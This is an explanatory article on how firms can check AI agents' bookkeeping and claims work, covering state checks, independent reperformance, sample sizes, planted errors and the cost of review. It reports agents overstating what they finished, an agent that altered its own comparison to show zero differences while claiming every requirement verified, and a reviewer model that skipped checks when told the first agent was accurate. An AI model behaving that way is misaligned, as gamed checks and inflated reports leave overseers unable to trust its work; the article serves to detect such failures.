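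The check also helped when a job with several parts was only partly finished but the software's reply overstated what it had done. Final claims were correct 51.9 percentage points more often, though this comparison had only 27 pairs. Wang caused the faults deliberately, mostly in artificial systems, so the experiment shows how much a state check helps when something goes wrong, but not how often that happens in a real office.

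Looking up the result can also stop an agent from doing a job twice. If an agent records an invoice but never receives confirmation, it may assume the entry failed and record the invoice again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana simulated this kind of failure with a small Gemini model in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). When faults were most common, the agent repeated an action in 76% of runs, compared with 20% when software checked the records before allowing another attempt.

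The final invoice record was correct in at least 96% of those runs, with or without the check, so testing only that record would have missed most of the repeated actions. Mansoor and colleagues also point out that checking whether the record exists isn't enough, because an interrupted job can leave a record with missing fields. Their software also compared the invoice number and the amount. The main drawback of a state check is that someone who understands the work has to write a condition like this for each kind of task.

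The agent should not write its own test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended in a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. In one task, two setups each had to invent a way to compare their output with the correct result, and both ended with zero differences. One repaired its output, while the other changed what it compared, much as a bookkeeper might enter a plug figure to make accounts balance.

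*StateAct* (2026) describes a more independent check. When an agent reports that it has finished, a second agent receives only the original instructions and access to the computer. It never sees the first agent's explanation, so a confident summary can't mislead it the way one may have misled the AI judges in Advani's tests. The second agent must find the requested file or record on its own, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the first agent created. If something is missing, the first agent has up to three chances to fix it.

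The check must also cover the whole result. In robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, software that automatically retried failed movements reduced false completion claims from 87.5% to 75.0% of failed attempts, but the robots completed no more tasks.

### Redoing the work

Where a state check can't show whether an answer is right, someone has to redo the work. In the bank example, a second accountant would reconcile the account from the statement and the invoices without seeing the agent's version. This would very likely reveal that the $845 paid the February invoice. It would not help if the agent and the accountant misunderstood the same rule, or if a document they needed was missing from the file.

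Montgomery advises against letting AI systems validate one another without a person or some independent logic, because one system can accept and reinforce another's mistake. Reperformance is expensive, so firms may be tempted to give it to another agent.

In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a Claude model reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. One figure was wrong in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. An instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified made little difference. A firm that tells its reviewing agent that the first agent is "97% accurate" may therefore get almost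 no review.

Reperformance is also useful when a firm changes its agent. Jason Bradley of Caseware, an audit-software company, gave an agent new instructions for financial statements and tested it on eight groups of accounting questions before and after. Its score on basic classification rose from 71% to 100%, but its score on the simplest questions, which asked for definitions, fell from 86% to 76%. The average score alone would not have shown this decline.

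### How many items to check

Most firms can redo only a sample of the work. If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a sample needs at least 299 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300 items, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A hospital that sends 10,000 claims a month could still have almost 100 wrong claims among them.

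Small samples often miss rare faults. Suppose an update to the hospital's software causes errors in 0.5% of claims, or 50 a month. A random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of missing them all. If the hospital checked 100 claims a month, it would need six months to have a 95% chance of finding an error, and by then it would have sent out 300 wrong claims.

The hospital has a much better chance of finding errors if it knows where they are likely. Suppose that in 500 of the 10,000 claims, a doctor added to the note after the software had read it. The hospital could take half its sample from these 500 and half from the rest. The table shows the chance of missing all 50 errors.

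| Where the 50 wrong claims are | 100 claims chosen at random | 50 from the late-addition group and 50 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All in the late-addition group | 61% | Under 1% |
| Spread evenly | 61% | 61% |
| All in the other claims | 61% | 77% |

The divided sample is far better if the hospital guesses correctly which claims are risky and somewhat worse if it guesses wrong, so it should keep sampling the claims it considers safe. It also has to weight the results by the size of each group. Five errors among the 50 sampled late-addition claims and none among the others would suggest about 50 errors in all 500 late-addition claims, which is 0.5% of the total number of claims, not 5%.

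In QuickBooks, transactions with an "AUTO" badge would make a sensible risk group. Other groups might be entries in "miscellaneous income", very large transactions, and anything the agent processed soon after an update.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the hospital must review 427 claims instead of 299 for the same 95% chance. A firm can estimate this share by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

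Suppose a manager adds 20 wrong entries to a copy of the month's books, and the reviewer finds 14 of them, along with 21 real errors. The reviewer seems to catch about 70%, so the books probably contained about 30 real errors, nine of which the reviewer missed. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real errors between 24 and 46.

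Airports do something similar. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells screeners immediately if they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low must take more training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, so a reviewer may become less reliable as an agent improves. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searching screens of letters found 68.0% of rare targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra screens with planted targets. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers had never planted.

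A firm therefore has to plant the kinds of error it is worried about, including omissions. For the bank account, it might record a customer's payment as new income, or remove a bill that the ledger should contain. The errors must also look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some airport images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which left an obvious duplicate, but 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

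Searching for letters is very different from reviewing accounts, so the size of the improvement may differ. An experienced person has to spend time preparing believable errors, and the firm must keep those errors out of its real records. A hospital that forgot to remove a planted code could bill Medicare for it.

### What turns up later

A firm discovers some errors only when a customer, a supplier or an insurer reacts. It can count reopened tickets, reversed entries, refunds, corrected claims and complaints, and compare the rates for work done by agents and by people. This takes little extra work because the firm already has most of the data. A manager who saw that staff later reversed 6% of an agent's entries in "miscellaneous income" but 1% of its other entries would know to check the agent's work in that account.

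These signals arrive late, and they miss errors that nobody complains about. An insurer may never notice that it overpaid, and a customer with an unsolved problem may give up. A customer may also open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one, so the firm should search by customer as well as by ticket. The counts also depend on how thoroughly people check the agent's entries, since an entry that nobody rereads won't be reversed.

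### What firms do and what they can show

The practices at Edgefield, Schellman and Karbon are sensible, but the people who described them gave no error rates from before and after the firms adopted them. The same is true of Armanino, where Montgomery recommends that every model have a named owner, a review schedule and an audit trail, with an independent check before anything reaches the ledger. Her story about the gloves shows that a manual review caught one mistake, but not how many others such reviews miss. The maker of Digits, which automates bookkeeping, also advises every business to have a qualified person review the books.

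Many companies use AI output without checking all of it. In a McKinsey survey cited by Accounting Today, 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said employees check all of its output before use. A similar share said employees check 20% or less. These are respondents' estimates for AI-generated content in general, and the survey did not measure how carefully employees checked.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* describes a 13-week randomized trial in which ten certified coders worked faster with AI assistance and remained as accurate. The coders stayed in charge of the codes, so the trial supports human review, but it doesn't show which part of the review mattered.

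Woosung Chun, DualEntry's finance chief, suggests asking vendors how often their product is wrong on each kind of task. This is good advice because, in DualEntry's test, models that understood accounting concepts reasonably well often failed at bank reconciliation and month-end close.

### Whether the time saved is worth it

Checking can use up much of the time an agent saves. Accountancy Age's *AI isn’t replacing accountants… it’s creating more work* (2026) reports that two-fifths of accountants lose four to ten hours a week correcting mistakes made by public AI tools. The figure comes from research by Dext, which sells a specialist alternative, so it may be an overestimate.

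Lijo uses data from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, to calculate how much review limits the speedup from AI. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Even if the AI's drafts were instant and perfect, someone who reviewed every draft would work only about 3.7 times as fast. With GPT-5, now an old model, the speedup was between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much work it took to fix a bad draft. Quicker review can raise the 3.7 limit much more than a better model can. An agent that attaches the matching invoice to each entry might therefore save more time than one that is slightly more accurate.

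A firm also has to count the errors that review misses. Suppose the agent saves 40 minutes on each of 100 reconciliations, after subtracting review time, but four more of them contain errors than before. The firm has saved 4,000 minutes, so it still saves time overall if each extra error takes less than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, to correct. A double-counted $845 might take less time than that if someone finds it in the first month, and much more if it has affected a year of tax and customer records.

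The same calculation can show that a fast tool loses time overall. In a study of consultants that Lijo reanalyses, those using GPT-4 finished a task 11.5 minutes sooner but gave the right answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those without it. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task that GPT-4 did badly. On that task, the tool was worth using only if each wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo.

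A firm may eventually want to stop checking a very reliable agent. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of the agent's drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, the firm would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. It would be wise to start counting again after a software update.
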